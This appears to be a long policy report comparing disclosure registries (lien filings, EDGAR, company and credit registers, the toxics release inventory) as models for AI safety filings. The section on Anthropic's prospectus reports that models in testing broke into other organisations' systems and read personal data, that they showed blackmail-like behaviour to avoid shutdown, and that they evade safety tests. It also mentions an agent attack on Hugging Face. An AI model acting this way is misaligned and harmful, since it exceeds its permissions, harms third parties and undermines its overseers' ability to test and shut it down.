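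Under the New York State Senate's *Priorities among Conflicting Security Interests in and Agricultural Liens on Same Collateral* (2014), a lender's priority over other lenders can date from its filing, even if it hasn't made the loan yet. A careful lender therefore files first, searches second and pays out the money last, because if it searched first, another lender could file between its search and its filing. However, a lender whose loan pays for the machine itself can sometimes come ahead of earlier filers, so Birch might have won if its loan had bought the machine.

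### Wrong names and different search rules

Lenders search by the borrower's name, so even a small spelling mistake can hide a debt. Under New York's *Effect of Errors or Omissions* (New York State Senate, 2014), a lien notice with the wrong name is "seriously misleading", and therefore ineffective, unless a search under the correct name would still find it using the filing office's "standard search logic", the fixed rules its computer uses to match names.

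A Florida case shows how much can depend on those rules. Live Oak Banking Company was owed about $3 million on two loans to a group of businesses that included 1944 Beach Boulevard, LLC. It filed notices against all of that company's property but wrote the name as "1944 Beach Blvd., LLC". When the company entered bankruptcy, its manager searched the register under the full name. The search opened on a page of twenty names in alphabetical order, and Live Oak's notices were on the page before.

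The borrower asked the bankruptcy court to declare the notices ineffective. The bank replied that anyone could have found them with one click. The question reached Florida's Supreme Court, which held in *1944 Beach Boulevard, LLC v. Live Oak Banking Company* (Lawson, 2022) that the state's register had no standard search logic, because it opened an alphabetical list that the user could browse in either direction. The exception for mistakes that a search would find could therefore never apply. A federal appeals court then ruled against the bank, according to *Imperfect Perfection* by the law firm Carlton Fields.

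The same mistake would have done no harm in a state whose search rules treated "Blvd." and "Boulevard" as the same word. Florida could have changed its search system after the ruling but had not done so three years later, according to *Secured Parties Beware* by the filing-services company Cogency Global. Any error in a borrower's name in Florida can still make a lender lose its priority over other creditors.

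Searchers can do everything right and still miss a claim. *Abolish the Article 9 Filing System* (Alces, 1995) repeats law professor Lynn LoPucki's list of ten ways this can happen. For example, an earlier lender may have filed under the borrower's former name, in another state, or against the machine's previous owner. The office may also have received a notice but not yet indexed it. Alces cites a 1989 estimate that as many as 20% of search reports contained an error. Computers have changed the work since then, so that figure is a poor guide to today's error rate.

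Even an official certificate didn't always confirm that a search was complete. When an American Bar Association task force surveyed filing offices in the early 1990s, thirty-four states reported that they issued certified searches. Only ten of them said the certificate confirmed that the report included every notice on file under the borrower's name. In two states, the certificate's only significance was its official seal.

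### Old notices and vague ones

A notice normally lasts five years, and the lender can renew it in the final six months. New York's register must keep the record for at least a year after the notice lapses, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the state's law, *New York § 9-522*. A search can therefore turn up claims that no longer have force.

A notice can also stay on file after the debt is repaid. *Generic Financing Statements Under Revised Article 9*, a note in the Texas Law Review, describes a company, Dough Boys, that bought two businesses from a man named Kazan and gave him a lien on the assets of one. Kazan's notice covered all of the company's property. Dough Boys repaid him within a year, but the notice remained. When the company later tried to sell both businesses, Kazan refused to narrow the notice, and Dough Boys promised him $60,000 to release it. A trial court ordered him to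 repay the money, but Alaska's Supreme Court reversed because Dough Boys had not shown that the notice itself caused any loss.

Lenders have a legal reason to write notices like Kazan's, because a notice gives them no protection for a machine it leaves out. Covering "all assets" costs nothing extra and can protect later loans to the same borrower. A revision of the law, which every state had adopted by the end of 2001, lets lenders use that phrase and file the notice without the borrower's signature.

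A second lender who finds an "all assets" notice learns only that another lender may have a claim on some or all of the borrower's assets. It then has to ask the borrower for the loan agreement and rely on the borrower to show it everything. The earlier lender doesn't have to answer the second lender's questions, though it may see a business reason to do so. If five banks are considering the same borrower, all five may have to make the same inquiries. The Texas note contrasts this with the rules for companies that sell shares to the public, which must publish the facts once, for all investors.

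These vague notices can save work. Many borrowers never seek a second secured loan, so a detailed public description of every lien would often go unused. Under the present system, somebody works out the details only when another lender needs them.

### The case for abolishing the filing system

Alces distinguishes two purposes of filing, which are to provide information about a borrower's finances and to set the order of lenders' claims. He thinks filing does the first badly and the second at too high a cost, because a claim that is cheap to file is expensive to verify. The lender's lawyer has to collect notices from every relevant office, read them and give an opinion on whose claim comes first, and a court can still disagree.

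His evidence on price comes from more than 100 bills at the law firm Bingham, Dana & Gould. Work connected with filing made up 3.6% of the average bill for large loans, 5.4% for medium ones and 4.2% for small ones, although "small" meant under $19 million. For small loans to leasing companies, the share reached 15.4%. On one $45 million loan to a borrower with property in 32 states, the lender's lawyers charged $467,100, of which $25,770 was for this work.

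That is a lot for paperwork, but only about 0.06% of the loan. By the rule for when reading is worthwhile, a lender that could lose the whole $45 million should spend this much if doing so reduces the chance of that loss by more than 0.06 percentage points. Alces argues that lenders can't know whether they are getting that much protection, because nearly all secured loans are repaid without anyone seizing the property. A faulty notice usually does no harm, so lenders may think the system works better than it does. Alces and Lloyd, in *An Agenda for Reform of the Article 9 Filing System*, point out that people often discover the fault only when the borrower is bankrupt.

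The price of private insurance also indicates what certainty about a lender's priority is worth. In 1994 an insurance agency told Alces that it would do all the searching and filing for a loan, and cover the lender if its claim ranked lower than expected, for a single payment of about 0.2% of the secured amount. On a fully secured $45 million loan, that would be $90,000, about three and a half times the lawyers' charge. The lawyers' fee doesn't buy the same protection, though, because a lender generally can't recover its losses from a lawyer who did the job carefully.

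Despite his paper's title, Alces would keep much of the system. He wants state filing offices to sell lenders a certificate that settles their priority among creditors. A state fund would cover losses caused by the office's mistakes. Lenders could instead file an ordinary notice for the usual fee, and anyone could still read the files.

If an office sold 10,000 certificates for $500 each and had to pay $300,000 for each of ten mistakes, it would take in $5 million, pay out $3 million and keep $2 million. Each mistake it avoided would save it $300,000, so it would have a strong reason to improve its index. Now the lender pays for most of these mistakes, and state officials gain little by preventing them.

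The plan's weakness is that someone in the filing office would have to make the legal judgment. Alces acknowledges that these offices have high staff turnover and few employees with legal training. Voluntary certificates could also attract mainly lenders with doubtful claims, since those with simple, safe claims might skip the fee. The office could refuse the doubtful claims, but then the lenders who most needed certainty wouldn't get it.

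### The defence of filing

The law professor Douglas Baird, whose argument Alces sets out, argues that without a register lenders would have to investigate each borrower more thoroughly, find somebody to guarantee that the property was free of other claims, or charge more interest. He thinks the register gives secured lenders exactly what they need, a warning that someone may have a claim that ranks ahead of theirs. For that purpose, it hardly matters that the notice is short.

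Filing also makes two kinds of fraud harder. A borrower can't easily pledge the same machine to several lenders who don't know about one another. A borrower and a friendly lender also can't backdate a document to get ahead of an honest lender, because the filing office records the date. A lawyer told Alces that before Georgia adopted Article 9, a lender there could perfect some claims with a private bill of sale, which made backdating possible.

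Baird's argument is convincing for secured lenders, but not for other creditors. A supplier that delivers flour to a bakery and sends an invoice usually has no lien. It could search the register, but a bank might take a lien on the bakery's ovens the following week and have first claim to them. Many suppliers instead add a little to their prices to cover customers who don't pay. Someone injured by the bakery's van is in a worse position, because they had no reason to search the register before the accident.

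Alces wants the system's defenders to prove that its benefits exceed its costs. That seems fair when they want to add more filings, but he hasn't proved that the costs exceed the benefits. He claims that his reform would save billions of dollars, yet his fee figures come from a single firm and don't show what its clients would have spent on investigations without a register. Ten years later, Lupica still considered the efficiency of secured lending as a whole unproven (*The Impact of Revised Article 9*, 2005).

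The states kept the filing system and, by allowing "all assets" notices, made it serve more to rank creditors' claims and less to publish information. People still propose replacing it. *Disrupting Secured Transactions* (Bradley, 2019) argues that people tolerated its faults because they had no better alternative.

### Whether lenders actually search

Adams and colleagues estimated that there were millions of searches a year in the United States in the mid-1990s. That is much more use than any AI disclosure is likely to get, but the count doesn't show how many lenders made loans without searching.

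The best accounts of lenders who don't search lien filings come from Bradley Smith, a practising lawyer, and two law professors, Alces and Lloyd. Smith, who worked on large loans to large companies, told Alces that filing was "of relatively limited importance" to his clients, who relied more on other checks. Alces and Lloyd found that some major lenders financing equipment purchases didn't search afterwards to check that their own notices were properly filed. Searches were slow in many places, and paying a private firm to speed them up could cost too much for a small loan.

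These accounts suggest that lenders neglect the register for very large loans, where they may have better information from the borrower, and for very small ones, where the search may not be worth the trouble. Both accounts date from the early 1990s, and neither gives a percentage.

A later survey, CSC's *UCC Article 9* (2016), has more respondents but a serious bias. It collected answers from more than 2,100 people who work with lien filings, about 1,200 of whom finished the questionnaire. The typical searcher used an outside search company to look for the exact name and variations of it at state level. CSC is itself one of those companies and didn't present the survey as scientific. People who never search would also have had little reason to take part.

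Even so, the use of search companies fits the older evidence. Lenders in the 1990s were already hiring them because public offices were slow.

Adams and colleagues wanted to go further and require states to sell their filing data in bulk, at cost, to private firms that would resell it to the public. Competition would give these firms a reason to build better search tools than the states had. The firms would also have a reason to charge as much as they could, but bulk sale at cost might limit prices by letting more firms enter the market. Two of the four people who made the proposal worked for West Publishing, which could have gained from it because its Westlaw service already carried an index of filings from seventeen states.

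### What a credit-reporting agency adds

A lien notice filed in 2024 does not show whether the borrower in 2026 is paying early or about to default. Credit-reporting agencies such as Dun & Bradstreet collect more current information from suppliers, who report what their customers owe and how late they pay. The agencies match these records with lien notices, court judgments and company registrations, then sell reports or scores to lenders and other suppliers.

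Lien filings and payment records cover different risks. Payment records can reveal trouble within weeks, as a business starts to pay its invoices thirty days late and then sixty, but they don't show a new lender where it would rank among creditors for repayment. A company that pays every supplier on time might still have a bank lien on everything it owns. The lien notice would reveal the bank's claim, but not whether the company had missed a payment.

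Payment records also cover only the suppliers that report to the agency. Suppose a distributor has ten suppliers, six of which report. If it pays those six on time and the other four two months late, its credit report will show no late payments. A business that knows which suppliers report has a reason to pay them first. As Alces notes, even a perfect record is evidence about future payment, not a guarantee of it.

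Credit-reporting agencies make it affordable to check a company's filings. A flour supplier wouldn't pay a lawyer to study a bakery's lien notices before delivering $3,000 of flour, but it might pay a few dollars for a score. Credit ratings are usually paid for by the borrower, but credit reports are usually bought by the people who read them, so a reporting agency has less reason to make the company look good. The agency can still make mistakes, such as attaching one company's unpaid judgment to another with a similar name, and a busy lender may not notice the error from the score.

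### Registers run by the state

Many countries also have a public credit register, so called because a public body, usually the central bank, runs it. It is not necessarily open to the public. Banks must report their loans to the register, and in return they can look up how much an applicant already owes. If five banks were each about to lend $2 million to the same company, the register could warn them that its total debt was about to reach $10 million. A lien register might not, because some of the loans could be unsecured.

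Compulsory reporting supplies the information that voluntary payment records miss, at least for bank loans. It doesn't normally include a supplier's unpaid invoices, so a private agency can still provide useful information. The United States has no compulsory register of business loans, and American lenders rely on private agencies.

Anyone can search the United Kingdom's company register, Companies House, online for free and read a company's accounts, the names of its directors and main owners, and the lenders with registered claims on its property. A plumber can check in a few minutes whether a new customer exists. A bank with 50,000 business customers has more use for a credit-reporting agency that takes the data in bulk, adds payment records and sends an alert when something changes. Free access helps both, but a count of website visits would miss most of the bank's use of the register.

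British anti-money-laundering rules also require banks to consult the company register. Since January 2020, a bank taking on a company as a customer has had to obtain proof that the company's ownership details are on the register. If the bank's own checks show a different owner, it must report the discrepancy to Companies House. The same requirements apply to some other businesses, including accountants and estate agents.

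For example, a company's register entry might name Ms Shah as the owner of 60% of its shares, while the documents it gives the bank show that Mr Reed bought them last year. The bank has to report the discrepancy, and Companies House can then ask the company to correct the entry. The bank can't rely on the register alone to meet its duty to identify the owners, so it has to compare the register with other evidence. This adds relatively little work because the bank is already investigating the customer.

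The duty produces corrections only about ownership, and only when a company deals with a bank or another business that the rules cover. A bank could also do the check just to comply and ignore what the entry implies about lending risk. But the duty helps correct errors that more publicity wouldn't, because most people who read a register have no evidence to check it against.

### Which features would suit AI safety filings

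A lien notice can be useful even if it contains almost no information, because it settles a legal right. Birch needed to know only that Alder's notice existed. A safety report doesn't affect the order in which lenders are repaid, so a bank that ignores a developer's frontier AI framework has the same claim to repayment as one that studies it. The report is worth reading only if its contents might change the loan. Vague wording therefore does much more harm in a safety report than in a lien notice.

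New York's disclosure statement is the closest AI equivalent to a lien notice, since a large frontier developer can't lawfully operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. A bank could check the state's list for a borrower's name in minutes. But a lender can use the filing date on any lien notice to work out when the notice will lapse. New York's list doesn't have to include filing dates, though adding them would be an easy improvement.

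Florida's trouble with "Blvd." is a good argument for permanent identification numbers. AI companies operate through subsidiaries, and their models often have similar names and several versions. A customer who searches a registry for "Larkfield 4" could miss a filing under "Larkfield-4 Pro" because of the hyphen. The identifiers that McKernon and colleagues propose would prevent this if contracts and product pages used them too.

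Alces's certificate would only partly work for AI disclosures. A filing office can settle a lender's priority because the law can make the office's decision final. An AI office could similarly certify that a developer had filed every required document by a certain date, but the certificate wouldn't make the model safe, and a bank might easily mistake a complete filing for a safe model.

Short public notices would suit readers with enough bargaining power to get answers when they privately ask for more. A large lender could use a notice that an incident report exists even if the report stayed confidential. A small customer would need an intermediary, much as the flour supplier does.

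The AI equivalent of payment records would be customers' reports of how often a model failed in ordinary use and what those failures cost. Nobody yet collects such reports on a comparable scale. Customers might contribute, as suppliers do, in order to see each other's reports. But AI failures are harder to record consistently than late invoices, which have an amount and a due date. Two hospitals might disagree about whether a misleading answer counts as a failure. Contracts may also forbid customers from sharing this information. An insurer with thousands of policyholders could partly solve these problems by requiring them to report failures in a common form.

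The most sensitive filings could be handled through a system modeled on public credit registers. Insurers would have to report AI claims to a state body and, in return, would see the combined claims for each developer. This would give them the loss history that they can't get from New York's confidential incident reports, without publishing the technical details. Smaller customers would still have no access, and with so few large developers, even combined figures could reveal a particular accident.

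The British duty to report discrepancies may be the most useful feature to copy. A similar law could require an insurer or auditor to tell the state's AI office if it learned that a developer had skipped a test promised in its framework. The office could not learn this from the framework itself. But the British duty concerns ownership, which is simpler than safety testing, and the AI rule would have to override confidentiality agreements. Developers might then show their insurers less, unless the insurers refused to cover them without seeing the records.

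## Who reads company filings at the US securities regulator

Researchers can count how often people open an American company's annual report. Companies that sell shares or bonds to the public must file these reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The SEC puts them in EDGAR, a free online database where anyone can read them immediately, according to the investment website Advisor Perspectives (2018).

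EDGAR fully qualifies as a disclosure registry because it holds the documents themselves, with their filing dates, and keeps the old ones. It is also much busier than any AI registry is likely to be. According to Ariannezhad (2022), it receives more than 3,000 new filings and hundreds of thousands of views a day.

### How often people open an annual report

When someone opens a filing, EDGAR's server records the visitor's IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection), the time and the page. The finance professors Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald requested these logs under the freedom of information law in 2013, and the SEC then began to publish them, according to the University of Notre Dame's *EDGAR Server Log*.

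Loughran and McDonald (2017) found in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* that, from 2003 to 2012, investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after the company filed it.

Even that figure may be too high for the typical company, because a few famous companies can raise an average. If ten companies averaged 28.4 requests and one of them received 200, the other nine would have averaged about nine.

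Companies without publicly traded shares received almost as many requests as companies with them. Some of these companies have to file because they have sold bonds to the public, so lenders may account for part of the traffic. But competitors, journalists and students also read annual reports.

Loughran and McDonald noted in a seminar abstract that requests also decline over the year after a filing, as one would expect if people mostly read annual reports as news. A bank deciding whether to lend to an AI developer could need the developer's safety documents in any month. If New York's office ever publishes a visitor log, steady traffic long after each filing would therefore be a more encouraging sign than a burst of visits on the first day.

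### Programs and people

Researchers can remove automated downloads from the count by setting a daily limit and treating any address that exceeds it as a program. A limit of a hundred filings, for example, would exclude all the analysts at a bank if they shared one address and together opened more than that, and it would count a program that opened ninety filings a day as a person. *Using the EDGAR log file data set* (2017) compares three methods of counting human views, which suggests that researchers have considerable room for judgement.

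The choice matters more as automated traffic grows. *How much is too much, how little is too little?*, an article about Loughran and McDonald's study, reports that requests from programs jumped after 2008 while requests from people stayed flat.

Excluding automated downloads gives a more accurate count of human readers, but it misses some of a registry's influence. An investment fund can download thousands of annual reports and use software to look for changes in them. If the fund then sells a company's shares because of a change, it has used the filing even though nobody there read it. Software could also process AI safety documents easily if they had a common format, so most of their use might be automated too.

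The logs also omit people who get the same information elsewhere. Li and Sun, in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, point to companies' own investor pages, Yahoo! Finance and Bloomberg. But they add that some companies send investors straight to EDGAR, and that data services often fit accounts into standard categories, which can misclassify the figures. Investors who want the footnotes also have a reason to open the original filing.

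The figure of 28.4 is therefore a poor estimate of how many people an annual report reaches, but it does suggest that few people read the original, even when it is free and money is at stake. A safety framework would probably depend on intermediaries at least as much as an annual report does, because fewer people have a financial reason to read it.

### When readers go back to old filings

Old filings seem most useful when the new one is hard to read. Baeza (2022), in *Investor Attention, Textual Style, and Insider Trading Plans*, used the EDGAR logs to show that investors look at more earlier filings from a company when its annual report is hard to read or negative in tone. The pattern is stronger for small companies and those that few analysts follow.

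A company's troubles may lead to both a confusing report and closer scrutiny, so the difficult writing may not be why readers return. Either way, readers use the archive most when they have the least help from others, which strengthens the case for a state archive of safety frameworks.

New York's office should also save its access logs from the start. The SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015) covers January 2003 to June 2017 and May 2020 to June 2025. The SEC no longer has the logs for the nearly three years in between, so nobody can now study who read filings in 2018 and 2019. The later logs also lack some of the information in the earlier ones.

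### A plan to regulate AI through the SEC

The SEC already has a deadline, a database and an enforcement staff, so it could collect information about AI risks without a new registry. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, October 2025) proposes doing this by copying the SEC's rule on cyberattacks.

Under that 2023 rule, a listed company has four business days to report a material cyber incident on Form 8-K, the form for urgent news. It must also describe in its annual report how it manages cyber risks. Strauss and colleagues want an equivalent 8-K item for AI incidents and an annual report section on AI strategy, management, risks and dependence on outside suppliers. Under their proposal, the SEC would also publish guidance on what to include and prosecute "AI-washing" (misleading investors about a company's use of AI).

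Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that might happen, courts weigh both how likely it is and how large it would be. Strauss and colleagues suggest that material AI incidents could include major outages, systematic model failures, errors that force a company to compensate many customers, and the loss of an outside model the company can't do without.

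Insurers would learn more from these reports than from the state incident reports, because these would be public and name the company. If OpenAI had been a listed company under this system and had decided on 20 July 2026 that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was material, its public report would have been due by 24 July, eleven days before the deadline for any confidential report to California.

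Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. Almost all were about commercial matters, such as licensing deals, computing contracts and financial results. The researchers call this a disclosure gap, although the count doesn't measure how many material failures there were to report.

Annual reports mention AI risks more often, but the mentions are not very helpful. In their 2024 reports, 56% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, named AI as a risk. Strauss and colleagues cite research that found the wording of such disclosures mostly superficial and standard.

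SEC staff wrote to companies asking for more specific statements about AI, which is direct evidence that the regulator read their filings and acted on them. But the SEC reviews filings as part of its job, and its letters don't show that lenders or customers also read and act on filings.

The cyber rule is the main reason to think the plan could work. Strauss and colleagues believe that the rule, together with strong enforcement, has made incident reports faster and easier to compare and has led companies to devote more resources to cybersecurity. Prosecuting companies that exaggerate their AI's abilities ("AI-washing") would be a natural start for the SEC, but that alone would do little to make companies report AI failures.

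### Companies too private to report

The plan had an obvious gap when Strauss and colleagues published it, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private. The law bars private companies from defrauding their investors but doesn't require them to file regular public reports.

Until 2012, a company generally had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders on its books. Congress then raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who aren't "accredited" investors, a category based mainly on income and wealth, and stopped counting employees who received shares as pay. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people can also count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want to reverse these changes so that very large companies can't avoid public reporting by raising money privately.

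Even a private developer can be named in EDGAR filings. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors counted 999 filings between 1 January and 17 July 2026 that named Anthropic, all by other companies. A lender willing to read them could have learned something about Anthropic from its investors and suppliers before Anthropic filed anything public itself, though many of the references may have been brief.

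Anthropic has since voluntarily filled part of this gap. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. It filed a public version on 26 October and an amended one on 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI also filed a draft, but the company has not published a prospectus. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected it to list in 2027, according to the Russian news report *Разработчик чат-бота ChatGPT OpenAI готов провести IPO в 2027 году* (ПРАЙМ, 2026). Until OpenAI publishes its prospectus, investors can't compare it with Anthropic's, though they can compare OpenAI's safety documents with those of other developers.

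### Harm to people who own no shares

A rule based on what matters to investors can leave out serious harm to everyone else. The state laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion of property damage. Paying for that damage would cost a developer worth $1 trillion only 0.1% of its value, compared with half for a developer worth $2 billion. A larger developer can therefore do more damage before the bill alone matters to its shareholders.

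Investors would probably care about such an incident because it could hurt the developer if a government halted the model or customers left. But a model that slowly made its users worse at their jobs might hurt many people without reducing the developer's sales.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's prospectus presents risks such as job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to Anthropic. About 30% of the prospectus's 240,000 words concern risks. He found one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI, and none of workers losing their skills.

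Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to other people. It would explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Anthropic's existing duties as a public benefit corporation could support this. Such a company must balance shareholders' profits with a wider public purpose, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. He thinks Anthropic's reports so far describe effort rather than results.

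His evidence comes partly from a register of 103 AI risks that he created with the charity Oxfam. Its cases include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, and a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying on AI. These cases don't appear to involve Anthropic's models, so it would be unfair to expect the company to answer for them. They better illustrate harms that the whole industry's disclosures could miss.

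Strauss and colleagues can reply that courts, investors and legislators already understand materiality, while the state laws depend on what they call arbitrary technical thresholds. That familiarity is an advantage, and the SEC's approach would also catch events that the state laws ignore, such as a week-long outage that might ruin a developer's quarter without injuring anyone. Neither kind of report can replace the other, because lenders would want to know about such an outage and the public would want to know about injuries.

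### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, while that of SpaceX, which also has an AI business, has 38 (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Uber's had 48 and Spotify's had 42, according to Xataka's Spanish article *El folleto para salir a bolsa de Anthropic incluye 94 páginas*.

Some of these pages describe the kind of event an insurer would look for. Xataka reports that a mistake during tests left four models connected to the internet. They entered other organisations' systems without permission, in sessions lasting up to 34 hours. One model found a password, made itself an administrator and read somebody's personal data. Anthropic also disclosed that its models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail to avoid being shut down, and that more capable models are better at evading safety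 tests.

Other passages describe the limits of Anthropic's knowledge. The company increasingly uses AI to speed up its own research, and it warned that its models could improve faster than its safety measures. It admitted that much of its evidence about this speed comes from "lagging indicators", which show a change only after it has happened (Mint's *Anthropic warns of 'catastrophic threat to humanity'*). It also told investors that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it, and then have to withdraw or retrain it at significant expense (The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*).

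Companies have a legal reason to include as many warnings as possible, because an investor will find it harder to sue over a risk that the company described in advance. The length of the risk section is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic is more dangerous or more honest than Uber. Xataka adds that candour about safety can serve as advertising to banks and insurers choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI.

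### The prospectus beside the safety documents

A developer can get into trouble for promising too much in a framework or warning too little in a prospectus. An investor who reads only the prospectus might conclude that almost anything could go wrong. The framework mainly describes what the company intends to do about those risks.

Anthropic's risk report is more useful than either for judging whether the company's precautions work. It assesses how far Anthropic's systems pose catastrophic risks and describes particular safeguards, such as monitoring its staff's use of its coding tool and checking proposed changes to its code. Anthropic redacted one appendix. An insurer would learn more from a few pages of this report than from another general warning that safeguards may fail, but would need the prospectus to find out what a failure might cost the company.

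The financial information is also far better than anything in the safety filings. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. A lender can work out that Anthropic's cash and short-term investments were nearly twice the amount due that year.

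A reader has to combine several documents to judge whether Anthropic would slow down for safety. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explains why it dropped an earlier commitment to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic also gives a commercial reason in its prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

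On the day the shares began trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and take as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe. He also said the company wouldn't bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That sounds firmer than the framework, but the state laws don't require a developer to keep promises its chief executive makes in speeches.

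Anthropic's staff have also spoken more bluntly about AI risk than the company does in its prospectus. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend), has said he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) mentions an Anthropic employee who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. The matching passage in the prospectus refers to possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build and run AI without proper safeguards, but gives no odds.

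### A share price to watch

Despite these warnings, Anthropic sold its shares for $83, above the $70 to $78 it had planned, and they began trading at $111.50. Buyers may have skipped the risk section, already known about the dangers, or thought the likely profits were worth the risk.

Newspaper reporters read the filing and reported its main warnings within days, so many investors could have learned about the test break-ins without opening EDGAR.

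Investors who disliked what they read could decline to buy shares or could sell them later, but they couldn't outvote Anthropic's founders. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can put pressure on the company mainly through the share price, which affects how cheaply it can raise money and how much its employees' shares are worth.

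Lenders can also watch the price of a company's debt. Before the listing, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and that its riskier debt seemed to be trading at a yield of about 8.5%.

The prices would still not reflect the worst risk, that AI kills everyone. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. No investor could profit from having predicted it, so a calm market would provide very little evidence about whether it was likely.

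For less serious dangers, researchers could compare Anthropic's share price before and after each new risk report, as others have done with companies' pollution data. With only one company to study, they would need many reports, or more listed developers, to separate the effect of a report from that of other news.

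## The US register of toxic releases and who reacted to it

Economists have used the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public register of the toxic chemicals that American factories release, to test how share prices respond to disclosures of danger. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a toxic gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) explains that the aim was to inform neighbours, consumers and environmental activists, who would then press factories to pollute less while the government kept its own enforcement costs low.

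### What factories file

In the years economists have studied most, a manufacturing plant had to file if it had at least ten full-time employees and made or used more than a set amount of a listed chemical. It filed a separate form for each chemical, giving the plant's name and address and the pounds released. The list started with about 300 chemicals and later grew to more than 600. About 23,000 plants filed for 1999, according to *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer, 2003).

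The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) figures on 19 June 1989. They covered 1987, so they were already about eighteen months old. Anyone could order a free paper copy or search an online database at a local library.

Most people probably learned about the figures from the press. The Philadelphia Inquirer named important polluters in Pennsylvania the day after the first data release, and national newspapers printed lists of the "top 100 polluters". The Los Angeles Times listed the names and addresses of local plants, with the health effects of what they released. Local papers seem to matter, since Campa (2012) found in *Press and Leaks* that a plant's emissions got more coverage when more newspapers operated nearby.

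### What happened to share prices

In *Pollution as News* (1995), Hamilton found that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out.

To get a figure like this, researchers use an event study, which compares a share's movement with what they would have expected on an ordinary day. They first use earlier prices to estimate how closely the share follows the market, then calculate:

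*abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)*

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it responds to the market. Suppose a company's α is zero and its β is 1.2. If the market rises 0.5%, the share should rise 0.6%. If the share falls 0.1% instead, its abnormal return is −0.7%.

An event study can show that a price moved unusually on a certain day, but not why. When the EPA published its figures in 1990, oil companies' shares did better than expected, but OPEC had announced an oil price increase on the same day. The method can also miss a real effect if investors already knew which companies polluted most.

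Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found that earlier studies treated companies' share price movements as independent, even though every company's figures came out on the same day. If investors were nervous about heavy industry that day for some other reason, fifty falling share prices might count as only one piece of evidence.

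Correlation between companies' returns can make their average much less precise. Suppose researchers average the returns of fifty companies, each with random daily movements of about 2%. If these movements are independent, the average has a standard error (its typical random error) of 0.28%, so a fall of 0.7% looks convincing. If the movements of each pair of companies have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises to 0.93%, and a fall of 0.7% could easily be chance.

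Bui tested this on oil companies, comparing about fifty that reported to the TRI with 30 to 35 that did not. She used prices from January to mid-June 1989 to predict returns, then looked at five trading days around the first release. By the usual method, the reporting companies' shares fell by about 0.7% on the day of the release, with a standard error of 0.3%. Bui then treated each group as a single portfolio, to allow for shares moving together, and looked at fifty trading days around the yearly releases. The reporting companies' returns were clearly unusual on four of those days, compared with the two or three expected by chance, and on two of the four they were unusually high.

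Bui's result weakens Hamilton's but doesn't overturn it, because Bui studied only the oil industry. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found that investors reacted differently to each, so results for oil may not apply to other industries.

Researchers could have the same problem with AI if New York published every developer's disclosure statement on one day. Frameworks would be easier to study because developers post them on different dates.

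### Whether the companies cleaned up

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This is the best evidence that investors changed what polluters did, but overestimates in the first year could also explain it. Many plants had little experience of estimating their releases, and some may have guessed too high. A company that reported 1 million pounds instead of its true 600,000 might have seen its shares fall, then reported a 40% cut when it learned to estimate properly, without releasing any less.

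Overestimates can't explain everything. Bui and Mayer examined one group of Massachusetts areas where plants had reported releases in 1987, and more than a third of those areas later reported increases.

Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that plants owned by private companies improved faster than those owned by publicly traded companies. Smaller plants and those close to their headquarters also improved faster. Private companies have no publicly traded shares, so something other than the stock market must have influenced at least these owners, and share prices were probably not the main source of pressure.

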